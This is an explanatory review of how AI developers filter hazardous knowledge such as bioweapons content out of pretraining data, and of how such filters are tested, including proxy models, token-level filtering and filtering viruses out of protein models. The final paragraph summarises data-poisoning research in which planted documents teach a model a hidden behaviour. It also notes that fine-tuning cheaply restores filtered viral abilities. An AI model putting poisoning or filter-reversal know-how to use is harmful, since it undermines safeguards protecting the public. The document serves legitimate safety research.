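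OpenAI's newer documents describe filtering in more general terms. OpenAI says it used "rigorous filtering" of the data for GPT-5.6 to maintain quality and "mitigate potential risks". Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions "safety filtering before training" in a list of routine steps. Neither description names a hazard, so either could refer to weapons knowledge, pornography or both.

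Anthropic has published an experiment with CBRN filtering, but its product documents do not make clear whether it uses such a filter on its main models. *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for a model released in June 2026, mentions "deduplication and classification" among Anthropic's ways of cleaning data but does not specify what the classifiers look for. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists its protections against chemical and biological misuse: classifiers that monitor conversations, access controls, rewards for reporting flaws, rapid responses to new attacks and security for the weights. The list does not include pretraining filters, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic does not use them, because the list is a summary and the company refers readers to a separate risk report for a fuller discussion.

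European rules have produced some new disclosures, but these contain little about hazard filtering. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows a form that has a field for the removal of illegal content. Anthropic filled it with a single sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Most of the text that *Deep Ignorance* removed, such as published virology papers, is legal, so a developer could complete this field accurately without mentioning a hazard filter.

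## Judging a filter by training models on its output

O'Brien and colleagues judged their hazard filter mainly by testing what models trained on its output had learned. Most developers of quality filters do the same, training a small model, called a proxy model, on each candidate dataset and choosing the filter whose model does best on a set of tests. This method has settled many questions about web data, but it works less well for hazards, because a small model may lack the dangerous ability no matter what text it trains on.

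### Why the more accurate classifier can be the worse filter

A classifier's accuracy measures how well it reproduces its labels, and the labels are only a guess about which text will help a model. *DataComp-LM* reports a test of how well people make this guess. Sixteen graduate students and professors who work on AI judged the quality of about 500 random documents, with three people judging each one. They agreed with each other 71% of the time on average.

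The team then measured how often each filter scored a document that people liked above one they did not. AskLLM, which prompts a language model about each page, did so about 82% of the time, and the fastText filters about 73%. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection had a Core score of about 28.5, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31. The best and worst fastText filters matched people's judgments about equally well, so human labels would not have helped to choose between them.

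Expert intuition can fail in the same way. Penedo and colleagues assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots of FineWeb would improve it, but a model trained on the result was barely better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in. To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on some of the text they had removed, and the model trained on the removed text was better.

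The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplication had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so the 2013 snapshot had probably lost the pages that stayed online for years and kept those that soon disappeared. The team went back to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

### Changing only the data

To compare filters fairly, developers hold everything else constant:

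1. They fix the model's architecture, its size and the training settings.
2. They apply each filter to the same pool of text and draw the same number of tokens from each result.
3. They train a new model on each sample.
4. They give all the models the same tests.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of the data, each with a different random sample of the text and different starting weights, and averaged their scores. They chose tests on which scores varied little between samples, rose steadily during training and were above chance for a model with 1.71 billion parameters. These are sensible criteria for choosing tests to judge a quality filter, but a test of weapons knowledge could easily fail all of them.

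DCLM defines five standard training runs of increasing scale, so that researchers can try many ideas with little compute and repeat the best ones with more. To check whether small-scale results hold at larger scales, DCLM compared ten ways of selecting data at several sizes. The last column of the table below shows how closely scores at each size correlated with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens.

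| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours per run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 | – |

A run at the smallest scale uses less than 1% of the GPU-hours of the 138-billion-token run, so a correlation of 0.838 is impressive. But a few very good or very bad methods can produce a high correlation even if the small runs misrank similar methods, which are the ones developers usually have to choose between.

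### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this directly by training models on 25 datasets, including several made with FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers at different thresholds. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

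The researchers treated the average score of the three largest models as the truth and counted how often a smaller model put two datasets in the right order. Guessing would be right half the time. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the 300 possible pairs correctly, using roughly 2% of the compute. The researchers also tried eight ways to extrapolate from several small model sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size.

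Reliability differed greatly between tests. Small models could predict results on ARC-Easy with very little compute, whereas HellaSwag needed much more, and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was almost unpredictable. Magnusson and colleagues explain this by comparing the gaps between datasets' scores with the variation between runs on the same dataset. If the variation is as large as the gaps, the ranking is mostly luck. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets.

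*DataDecide* also reports a partial remedy, which is to compare the small models by the probability they give to the right answer. This probability can rise long before the right answer overtakes the others and changes a multiple-choice score. With this measure, two programming tests went from nearly useless to about 80% reliable, though two mathematics tests stayed close to useless. *DataDecide* is now a testbed for other such measures, including those in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which try to rank datasets without using the final tests.

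### The learning rate can reverse the result

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to this design's use of the same training settings for every model, because the best settings depend on the data. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. They trained one 125-million-parameter model on DCLM's data and another on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM's data produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

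In a company, one team often chooses the data and another then tunes the training settings to suit it. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should look for the dataset that produces the best model after this tuning. They compared 23 datasets in over 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the datasets' results on small models and on tuned large ones was below 0.75. Lowering the small models' learning rate below 0.0001 raised this correlation above 0.92 for all three model families tested.

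These figures are easier to compare with *DataDecide* when converted to shares of correctly ordered pairs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.92 means about 88%. At standard learning rates, the two studies therefore roughly agree on how reliable small runs are. But Wang and colleagues show that much of the error is avoidable. They also show that the standard learning rate gave correlations near zero or below for many kinds of text, which the averages hide.

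Their explanation starts with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in a model's loss, or prediction error, on a separate validation text is approximately

change in loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × b

Here a measures how well a step that improves predictions of the training data also improves predictions of the validation text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces the benefit of a large step. Both depend on the dataset. When η is tiny, η² is far smaller, so only a matters. At larger values of η, b can reverse the ranking of two datasets. In the invented example below, dataset A has a = 10 and b = 6, while dataset B has a = 8 and b = 4.

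| Learning rate (arbitrary units) | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.78 | A |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 | B |

Dataset A can lower the loss on the validation text more than dataset B, but it needs a lower learning rate. At its best rate, about 1.7, A lowers the loss by 8.3, while B lowers it by 8.0 at its best rate of 2. A team that used a rate of 2.5 for both would choose B, even though it would have chosen A if it had tuned the rate for each dataset.

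Wang and colleagues suggest learning rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001 for proxy models, compared with the usual 0.0003 or so. They prove that low learning rates preserve dataset rankings for a much simpler type of model, but their evidence for language models is experimental and only covers models with up to 1 billion parameters. All their runs used each document only once. A model trained this way also learns very little. Its loss mostly reflects how similar the training data is to the validation text, so the loss cannot show whether the model has acquired a skill.

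### When the ranking depends on scale

Better settings for the small run cannot help if the best dataset changes with scale. It might change because a strict filter forces long training runs to repeat text, but not short ones. At every scale in DCLM, the pool is about 57 times as large as the training set, so a filter can discard more than 98% of the pool before any text has to repeat.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of passes through the data can differ even between very small models. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes than with 24, while one with 80 million parameters did better with 24.

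*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes the most extreme reversal. As compute increased, unfiltered web text went from the worst of six datasets to the best. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered sets. A developer who tested only small models would have concluded that filtering always helps. But the reversal may matter little for now. For the full 240-trillion-token pool, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would overtake text cleaned with simple rules at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

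Reflection AI used several of these lessons in developing Beam. It tested every change to the data on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used for each token), compared with Beam's 23 billion. Models with fewer than half a billion gave little useful information. To reproduce the effects of repetition, the company shrank each data source in proportion to the length of the training run, so that a small model made about as many passes through it as Beam would.

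Reflection AI expresses each result as compute efficiency. It fits a curve that predicts the baseline's loss from its training compute. If a model trained on newly filtered data achieves a loss that the baseline would need 10% more compute to reach, the new filter's compute efficiency is 1.1. The company found that random variation could produce changes of up to 5%, so it required improvements to exceed 5% and hold across model sizes.

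Even when researchers train proxy models at a carefully chosen series of increasing sizes, the largest is still smaller than the final model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that proxy models alone can never show that a result holds at larger scale, and that researchers have to check it with larger runs.

### Anthropic's experiment with six detectors

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to a CBRN filter in August 2025. They began with six ways of detecting harmful text:

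| Detector | How it identifies CBRN text | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | Much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted classifier | Follows a "constitution", a written account of what counts as harmful | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Checks whether a model trained on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
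| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but with a model that has harmful documents in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Adds up evidence from words and word pairs | fastText |
| Named entities | Measures how densely a document mentions names from a list | None |

The two holdout-loss detectors estimate a likelihood ratio, much like the ideal quality classifier described earlier. They compare a document's probability under a model of harmful text with its probability under a model of general text.

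On the synthetic test documents described earlier, the prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. The researchers left the named-entity detector out of this test because it was designed to catch only some kinds of harm. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so all the filters they later tested used the fine-tuned classifier for the first pass. One filter used that classifier alone, one added the prompted classifier as a second step, and one also flagged documents that the named-entity detector caught.

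The researchers then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have learned less simply because it had less training data.

For multiple-choice tests, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived the filter:

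score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

Accuracy on WMDP's questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the score was 5.8 / 8.7, or about 0.67. The filter therefore removed 33% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The same result is a fall of 2.9 percentage points, or 9% of the original accuracy. The 33% is the fairest of these figures, because no filter should push a model below chance. But it makes the effect seem larger than it is, since the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance to begin with.

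Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take 5 or 6 points, so it is unlikely to be zero. But the true uncertainty is probably larger. A test would need about 14,000 questions to bring sampling error alone down to 0.4 points, and WMDP-Bio has 1,273, so the ±0.4 must leave out some of the chance variation in which questions the test contains. The researchers also chose their threshold after comparing results at several, which tends to favour one that did well by chance.

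At this threshold, the filter did not significantly reduce any of the harmless abilities tested: general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code and mathematics. Across thresholds, only the mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

### Why the better detector made the filter worse

Adding the prompted classifier as a second step cancelled the benefit of the first, despite its higher F1 score. Adding the named-entity detector made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents that mention those names.

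Chen and colleagues suggest a second reason for the failure, besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents. The boundary between harmful and harmless text may be hard to describe in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples, which is how the fine-tuned classifier learned it.

A second step that only rechecks documents the first has flagged can be harmful, because it can return documents to the training data but cannot find any that the first step missed. If the filter worked this way, the documents the prompted classifier returned must have contained much of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

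This suggests another possible explanation, which the researchers do not mention. Many WMDP questions are about technical facts that appear in ordinary research papers, and a model asked to find violations of a weapons policy might reasonably clear such papers. The prompted classifier could then have been right about which documents were harmful, while WMDP measured broader technical knowledge. The training runs show which filter lowers the WMDP score, but not which is better at removing harmful documents.

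Still, no one would have discovered the problem from the F1 scores, so the experiment supports checking hazard filters, as well as quality filters, by training models on their output.

### When a small model has nothing to lose

A filter cannot remove an ability that the model would have lacked without it. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on WMDP, which left little room for any filter to lower the score. On a harder test, such as diagnosing why a laboratory procedure failed, a small model might do no better than guessing with or without the filter. That result would not be evidence about the filter, but a careless developer could read it as proof of safety.

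Shrinking the training run also makes rare text disappear. Suppose that, after filtering, 500 copies of a dangerous fact remain in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A random sample of 28 billion tokens, the amount Penedo and colleagues used to test filters, would contain about one copy. The small model would probably not learn the fact, but training on the whole corpus would include it 500 times. Reflection AI's method of shrinking each source doesn't solve this. A rare passage will usually be missing from the smaller source, and if it is included, it will appear too often.

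Larger models may also learn more from what a filter leaves in. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models with 330 million parameters benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, while the smallest models did worse with them. Casper and colleagues list as a related open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless documents that a filter lets through. They point to evidence that language models can piece together knowledge that no single training document states. Testing a filter on a small model that cannot do this would make the filter look more effective than it is.

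In small runs, these problems all tend to make every candidate hazard filter look safe. A misleading small run for quality filters, by contrast, can favour either candidate, and the mistake wastes some compute.

### Small differences and noisy tests

Comparing two hazard filters is harder than comparing a filter with none, because both filters may leave a model scoring close to chance. On WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so scores of 27% and 28% are almost impossible to tell apart. Developers would need around 31,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if both models answered the same questions and tended to get the same ones right.

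More test questions would not remove the variation between training runs. If that variation were as large as the 2 points that Magnusson and colleagues sometimes saw at 1 billion parameters, two models trained on the same data would quite often differ by as much as Anthropic's filtered and unfiltered models did. Larger models and other tests may vary less, but developers would have to train several models on each dataset to find out. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of FineWeb, which improves the average but is too few to measure the variation well.

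Quality filters are easier to compare than hazard filters because they change most of the training data. DCLM's filter discards 90% of the documents that reach it. Two hazard filters might disagree about only 1% of the corpus, so 99% of the training compute would go to text that both filters treat the same way.

### Knowing the answer and being able to do the work

WMDP tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model can guess many of the biology answers from the options alone. Someone trying to make a weapon would also need to plan the work, adapt published methods to the available equipment and work out why experiments failed. A model could lose many of the facts in WMDP and still help with these tasks by reasoning from general biology, or it could keep the facts and be of little practical use.

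Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such tests. In early 2026, an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse publicly explained why the company had decided pretraining filters were not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant text had fairly small effects on models' abilities in these fields. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor conversations.

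A *Deep Ignorance* researcher welcomed the explanation but thought it had too little detail to change anyone's mind about filtering. It left out how much ordinary science the models had lost, how good the filters were, and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. It also left unclear whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks written by experts, and which conclusions came from experiments and which from extrapolation. The researcher acknowledged that the *Deep Ignorance* results came from 7-billion-parameter models and multiple-choice tests, and that nobody knows how precise filtering can be.

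The two positions are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic's experiment removed a third of a weak model's margin on WMDP, a real effect, but a company that wants assurance about its most capable models needs a much larger one. O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with models whose weights are public. Developers of these models cannot monitor conversations, so a partial reduction in knowledge may be worth having.

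The main factual question is whether a filter has less effect on larger models. Some participants in the discussion thought this plausible, because a more capable model can infer more of what the filter removed, while others replied that nobody had shown it. Anthropic's unpublished results may be relevant, but outsiders can't check them.

### Better ways to test a hazard filter

The most direct way for developers to answer that question is to train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and plot the gap between them on tests of hazardous knowledge. If the gap narrowed with size, they would know not to trust the small runs. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher said that two research groups wanted to do this but lacked the compute. A large company could include such pairs in the small training runs it already does for other reasons.

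Developers could also use more sensitive measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues warn that a small model may give higher probabilities to all the answers, right and wrong, just because it has read more about the subject. One solution is to also test models on harmless questions from neighbouring fields. If filtering lowers the average log-probability of correct answers by 0.30 on hazardous questions and by 0.05 on ordinary biology questions, only the difference of 0.25 is specific to the hazard.

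Training whole models from scratch is wasteful when two filters disagree about only a few documents. A developer could instead start with one fairly capable model trained only on text that both filters keep, then train one copy on the disputed documents and another on the same amount of ordinary biology text. If only the first copy improved on hazardous questions, the stricter filter was right to remove at least some of those documents. NVIDIA compared groups of web pages in a similar way when it built Nemotron-CC. When testing hazard filters, the developer would have to keep the first copy secure and delete it afterwards.

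*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) addresses a similar problem with reasoning, which small models also do badly. It looks for a measure of a small model (for example, one with 1 billion parameters) that correlates as closely as possible with a much larger model's test score. The same approach could work for dangerous skills, but finding the right measure requires large models trained on different datasets, and hardly any exist for hazard filters. Researchers can practise on a harmless subject, as *DETER* does with medicine, but the results may not carry over to hazards.

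To test practical skill, experts could write open-ended tasks in planning and troubleshooting and give them to the largest filtered model available, with and without access to a search engine. Only a capable model can attempt such tasks, so developers would have to save them for the one or two filters that had done best in the small runs, rather than use them to choose among dozens. They could run this check before relying on a filter for a model that the public can use.

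## How missed and mislabelled text affects what a model learns

A quality filter's mistakes usually do little harm, but when a hazard filter misses a dangerous page, the model trains on it. Researchers have begun to measure how much a model learns from missed pages, usually by trying to remove a harmless subject, such as medicine, from the training data and then testing what the model knows about it.

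### Learning from leftovers

The larger models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* benefited even from documents with shuffled words. The paper suggests that a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still helps a model connect France with Paris. Models may also learn from fragments of dangerous text that get past a filter.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, using a classifier based on short word sequences to filter out anything newer. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had still clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger model had also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering, although the modern Claude models they used in the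 later chat training may also have contributed. The case shows that a model can learn from text a filter misses, but not how much text that takes, because they do not report how much newer text got through.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a filter that missed half of its target text because only half of the training data had labels. The models had 800 million parameters and were trained mostly on general text, plus about 1% on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After the filter removed the labelled text on these four subjects, the models still predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Some of this ability would survive even a perfect filter, because general text also helps a model predict virology papers.

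### Removing tokens instead of documents

The most detailed measurements come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb.

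Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because a document filter has to keep or delete a whole page. One page in their data described a hydroponic farm and mentioned *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. They used two methods. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

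To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic:

1. They took the features of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One Claude model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
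3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. All of "insert the catheter" could then count as medical, instead of only "catheter".

A classifier trained on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical, extended the labels to the whole corpus. It was a linear classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter language model that reads text in both directions. It needs the context on both sides of a word to tell, for example, whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a similar classifier built on the larger ModernBERT-Large.

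For comparison, Rathi and Radford built a document classifier using labels from Claude Sonnet 4. It had a higher F1 score than the token classifier, 0.94, but made a worse filter. The two scores are not directly comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts tokens. The researchers varied both classifiers' thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered text. For the same damage to medical predictions, token filtering consistently damaged biology predictions less.

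The gap between document filtering and token removal was much larger for the 1.8-billion-parameter models. The model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute, while the one trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

Compute for training runs like these grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model matched one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a fitted line beyond the data and is less certain than the figure of 30.

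A model that was never trained to predict medical words may also give them low probabilities even if it has learned more medicine than those probabilities suggest, so Rathi and Radford tested the largest models in other ways. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Claude rated the token-filtered models' written answers to health questions about ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, and document filtering had a weaker effect. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on scores in other subjects.

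The researchers also tested whether models trained on little medical text could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed from its data refused these questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

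Studies disagree on how much harder token filtering is to reverse than document filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took nearly nine times as much text to undo as document filtering. *DETER* compared the two methods in models of up to about a billion parameters and found a smaller difference, from 1.3 times for its smallest model to 2.2 times for its largest. In that largest model, token filtering also harmed biology performance more than document filtering did. *DETER*'s document filter was strict, removing a fifth of the training text, which may explain some of the disagreement.

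### What wrong labels cost

To measure the cost of mistakes, Rathi and Radford took their best classifier's labels and flipped a random share of them, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the labels from the sparse autoencoder, so if they flipped a share r, the total error rate was

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raised the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Models with up to 521 million parameters were then trained on the filtered text. The first few extra errors weakened the filter a lot, and later ones mattered less and less. The compute slowdown followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by about the same factor.

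As a simplified example, suppose a corpus has 10 billion medical tokens and the slowdown is inversely proportional to the share the filter misses.

| Share missed | Medical tokens left | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 million | 100 |
| 2% | 200 million | 50 |
| 10% | 1 billion | 10 |
| 50% | 5 billion | 2 |

Raising a filter's recall from 98% to 99% halves the medical text left in the training data. If the filter misses half of the medical text, raising recall by one percentage point reduces what is left by only 2%.

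Real classifiers don't make random mistakes, though. Randomly flipped labels leave a few words from every medical topic in the training data, while a real classifier may miss nearly everything on one topic or in one style. The average damage could be the same in both cases, but a model trained on the real classifier's filtered data might know a great deal about the topic that got through, and for a hazard filter that could be the topic that matters most.

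One remedy is to lower the threshold so that the filter removes more text. Suppose the same invented corpus also has 990 billion non-medical tokens. A moderate filter that removes 90% of the medical tokens and 2% of the others leaves 1 billion medical tokens and 970 billion others. An aggressive filter that removes 99% of the medical tokens and 40% of the others leaves 100 million and 594 billion. The aggressive filter therefore leaves a tenth as much medical text as the moderate one, but about 60% as much of everything else. A large enough model can partly compensate by learning more from each remaining page.

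Rathi and Radford's experiments support this reasoning. As models grew towards 521 million parameters, the more aggressive filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and preserving general ability, although they also made models somewhat worse at everything. They conclude that even poor classifiers can make good filters if the developer has enough compute. But they varied the threshold of their best classifier, so they did not directly test a poor one. The trade-off is also worse for a rare hazard, because nearly everything such a filter removes would be harmless.

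Classifiers may also improve without better labels. In one test, Claude labelled whole sentences or documents as medical, and every token in them was given the same label. Classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. Their filters still worked, but fell further behind as model size increased.

In another test, a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled half of the training data, and the 224-million-parameter version learned from those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one when both classified tokens, but was consistently less accurate when both classified documents. The number of labels may partly explain the difference, since the token classifier learned from millions of labels and the document classifier from only tens of thousands. Random mistakes average out more easily over millions of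 examples, but mistakes that the annotator makes consistently would probably remain.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so filtering them involves much less guesswork than filtering text. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in a sequence. They can help design medicines, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

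*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tests four filters on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the database entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

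Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions of other proteins. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

| Test proteins | Gain in correlation from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered | The same gain with all viral proteins removed |
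|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For the family that includes influenza, filtering barely changed the correlation at 3 billion parameters. An average over all viruses could therefore hide that a filter has little effect for a particular virus.

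Removing more data made the filter only modestly more effective. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but did 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, and even for the largest model it took at most 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost less than $80. Larger models cost more to restore, so the expense could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the sequences, but most are public. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes are uncertain. Even so, the low cost shows that accurate labels alone do not make a filter hard to undo.

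### Confining what the labels miss

Another approach is to train on the target text but store what the model learns from it in parameters that developers can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the target subject and treat each document according to its label:

| Label | Treatment during training |
|---|---|
| Confidently on the target subject | Only the reserved parameters change |
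| Confidently on another subject | The reserved parameters are off, and only the others change |
| Uncertain or missing | All parameters can change |

Selective gradient masking reserves some of a model's parameters for a target subject and sets them to zero after training. It is meant to work even when many documents on that subject have no label. Once the reserved parameters have learned the subject from labelled documents, the model tends to use them for unlabelled documents on the same subject, so what it learns from those documents also goes mostly into the reserved parameters. Measurements of how strongly each document changed each group of parameters supported this explanation.

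In their first test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and just 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the information in the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. An ordinary filter's leakage is 100% by this measure, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

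Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, so Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test, removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the site's topic labels. They compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its performance on the other three subjects was between theirs. Its general ability dropped by as much as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weaker one.

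Roland and colleagues used a related method in their test with half the labels missing. Models trained with ordinary filtering did as well on the filtered subjects as an unfiltered model at 85% of its training. The related method lowered that figure to 60%, which is a clear improvement, but the models still knew a good deal about the subjects the filtering was meant to remove.

Both methods need more testing on rare hazards. Biology made up nearly 4% of the Wikipedia text, far more than weapons knowledge would in a web corpus. A rare subject offers fewer labelled documents for training the reserved parameters. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Developers would also have to protect the full model, because it contains the dangerous knowledge until they delete the reserved parameters.

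### Whether larger models need more accurate filters

So far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the protein researchers up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more about particular subjects, so they lose more when a filter removes text about one of them.

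Rathi and Radford's result is the most relevant to missed text, because their classifier made the same kinds of errors at every model size. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model's data would have contained about 30 times as many missed medical tokens as the smallest's, but the effect of filtering still grew with model size.

However, these studies compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, so the gap can widen even as the filtered models get better with size. Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model still predicted medical text better than their smallest unfiltered model, and the filtered protein models also improved with size. A filter could keep getting more effective by this measure while the filtered models slowly became dangerous.

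Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. They cite research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack needed nearly the same number of planted documents across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If dangerous knowledge worked the same way, a filter that missed a fixed share of it would let through more than enough documents to teach it in a large corpus. But attackers write poison to teach one simple behaviour, whereas a laboratory method may involve many facts scattered across different papers.

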